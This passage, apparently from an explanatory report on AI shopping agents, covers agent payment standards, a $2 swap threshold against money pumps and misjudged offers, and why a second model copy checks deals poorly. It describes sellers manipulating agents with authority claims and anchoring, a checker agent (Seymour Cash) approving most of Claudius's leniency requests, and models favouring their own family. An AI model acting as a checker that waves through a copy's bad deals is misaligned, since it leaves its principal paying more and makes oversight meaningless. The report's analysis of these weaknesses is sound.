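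Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the 2026 version of the protocol added purchases without the person present, and that the protocol was moving to the alliance, an industry standards body. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance's payments group will also draw on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing its own way to share what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Records of what a consumer authorized can help settle a dispute over an unauthorized purchase, but they offer little help to someone whose agent paid too much while staying within the permitted price.

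### The cost of an artificial status quo bias

A principal could also give its agent a status quo bias on purpose, by having the scaffold refuse any swap unless the agent expects to gain at least $2. This margin offers some protection against money pumps to an agent with cyclic preferences, though an agent without such preferences doesn't need that protection.

Suppose the agent thinks B is $1.50 better than A, C is $1.50 better than B, and A is $1.50 better than C. Without the rule, a trader could charge the agent almost $1.50 for each swap, but with the rule the agent refuses every swap. If each step looked $2.50 better, the agent would still pay up to 50 cents a swap with the rule, or $1.50 for all three swaps, compared with almost $7.50 without it.

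The rule also rejects gains below $2. Suppose the agent receives four unrelated offers, worth +$1, +$1, +$3 and −$1 to its principal. An agent with perfect judgment would accept the first three and gain $5. An agent that accepts every offer would gain $4. An agent following the rule would accept only the third and gain $3, giving up $2 in gains to avoid a $1 loss. If there were three −$1 offers instead of one, accepting every offer would gain only $2, less than the $3 gained by following the rule.

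These figures assume that the agent knows what each offer is worth. The next table shows the results for the original four offers if the agent misjudges them all by the same amount. Without the rule, the agent accepts any offer that looks like a gain.

| Agent's error | Total without the rule | Total with the $2 rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $3 |
| Overestimates by $1.50 | $4 | $5 |
| Overestimates by $3 | $4 | $4 |
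| Underestimates by $1.50 | $3 | $0 |

The rule works best when the agent is moderately too optimistic. If the agent overestimates each offer by $1.50, the bad offer looks like a 50-cent gain, so the agent rejects it and still accepts the good ones. If it overestimates by $3, the bad offer looks like a $2 gain, and the agent accepts all four offers, as if there were no rule. In general, a losing deal can pass only if the agent overestimates it by more than the threshold. If the agent is too pessimistic, the rule makes it reject even the best offer.

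A seller can cause errors of this size deliberately. In *Incumbent Advantage*, a claim of authority was worth about $3 on a $20 order. A $4 threshold would block any losing deal that such a claim made look $3 better, but it would also reject all four offers in the example, even if the agent estimated their value accurately. Having software enforce the $2 threshold wouldn't help, because the software would still rely on the agent's mistaken estimate.

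### Why a second copy is a weak check

Asking another copy of the model to approve each deal looks like a way to catch mistaken estimates. It helps only if the copy makes different mistakes. If each copy approves a bad deal with probability p, and r is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that both approve it is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each copy approves a bad deal 20% of the time (p = 0.2), two independent copies both approve it 4% of the time. If the correlation r between their decisions is 0.5, both approve it 12% of the time. If they always agree, the rate stays at 20%, and the principal pays for a second copy that blocks no additional bad deals.

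Copies share their training, which may help explain why Seymour Cash approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency. A checker that reads the same conversation also sees the same persuasive claims. A copy might well be as pleased with a bad deal as the buyer that made it. In 32 of 50 negotiations that researchers examined in the study of anchoring, GPT-4o buyers reported more satisfaction after the seller had anchored, although they had agreed to higher prices. One buyer paid $2,450 for an apartment instead of $2,150 and rated the process and the relationship more highly.

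Oh and colleagues (2025) found that most models closed more deals with opponents from their own family. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets, and the two Gemini models did so in all five. The study did not test copies as checkers, and related models may simply bargain in compatible ways, so this is only weak evidence that a copy would be too agreeable as a checker.

A checker would be more independent if it ran on a different model and saw the invoice, the market price and the principal's limit, but not the conversation. Ordinary software can check whether a price is below cost, so the principal doesn't need a second model for that.
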